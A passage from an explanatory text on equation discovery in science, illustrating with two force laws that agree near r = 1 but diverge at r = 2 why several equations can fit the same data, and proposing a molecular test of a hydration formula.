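Such tests are necessary because a good fit rarely singles out one equation. In *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026) learn equations directly from data, without a teacher, and stress that several equations can fit equally well while implying different mechanisms. For example, the force laws 1/r² and 3 − 2r both give 1 at a distance of r = 1, and they give 0.83 and 0.80 at r = 1.1. Nobody could tell them apart using slightly noisy measurements between those distances. At r = 2 they give 0.25 and −1, so the first force has weakened while the second has changed direction.

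A new measurement is most useful where the competing equations disagree. To test the hydration formula, chemists could compare pairs of molecules of the same size with the same polar groups, where the groups are spread out in one molecule and close together in the other. If the formula is right, the molecule with the spread-out groups should pass into water more readily.
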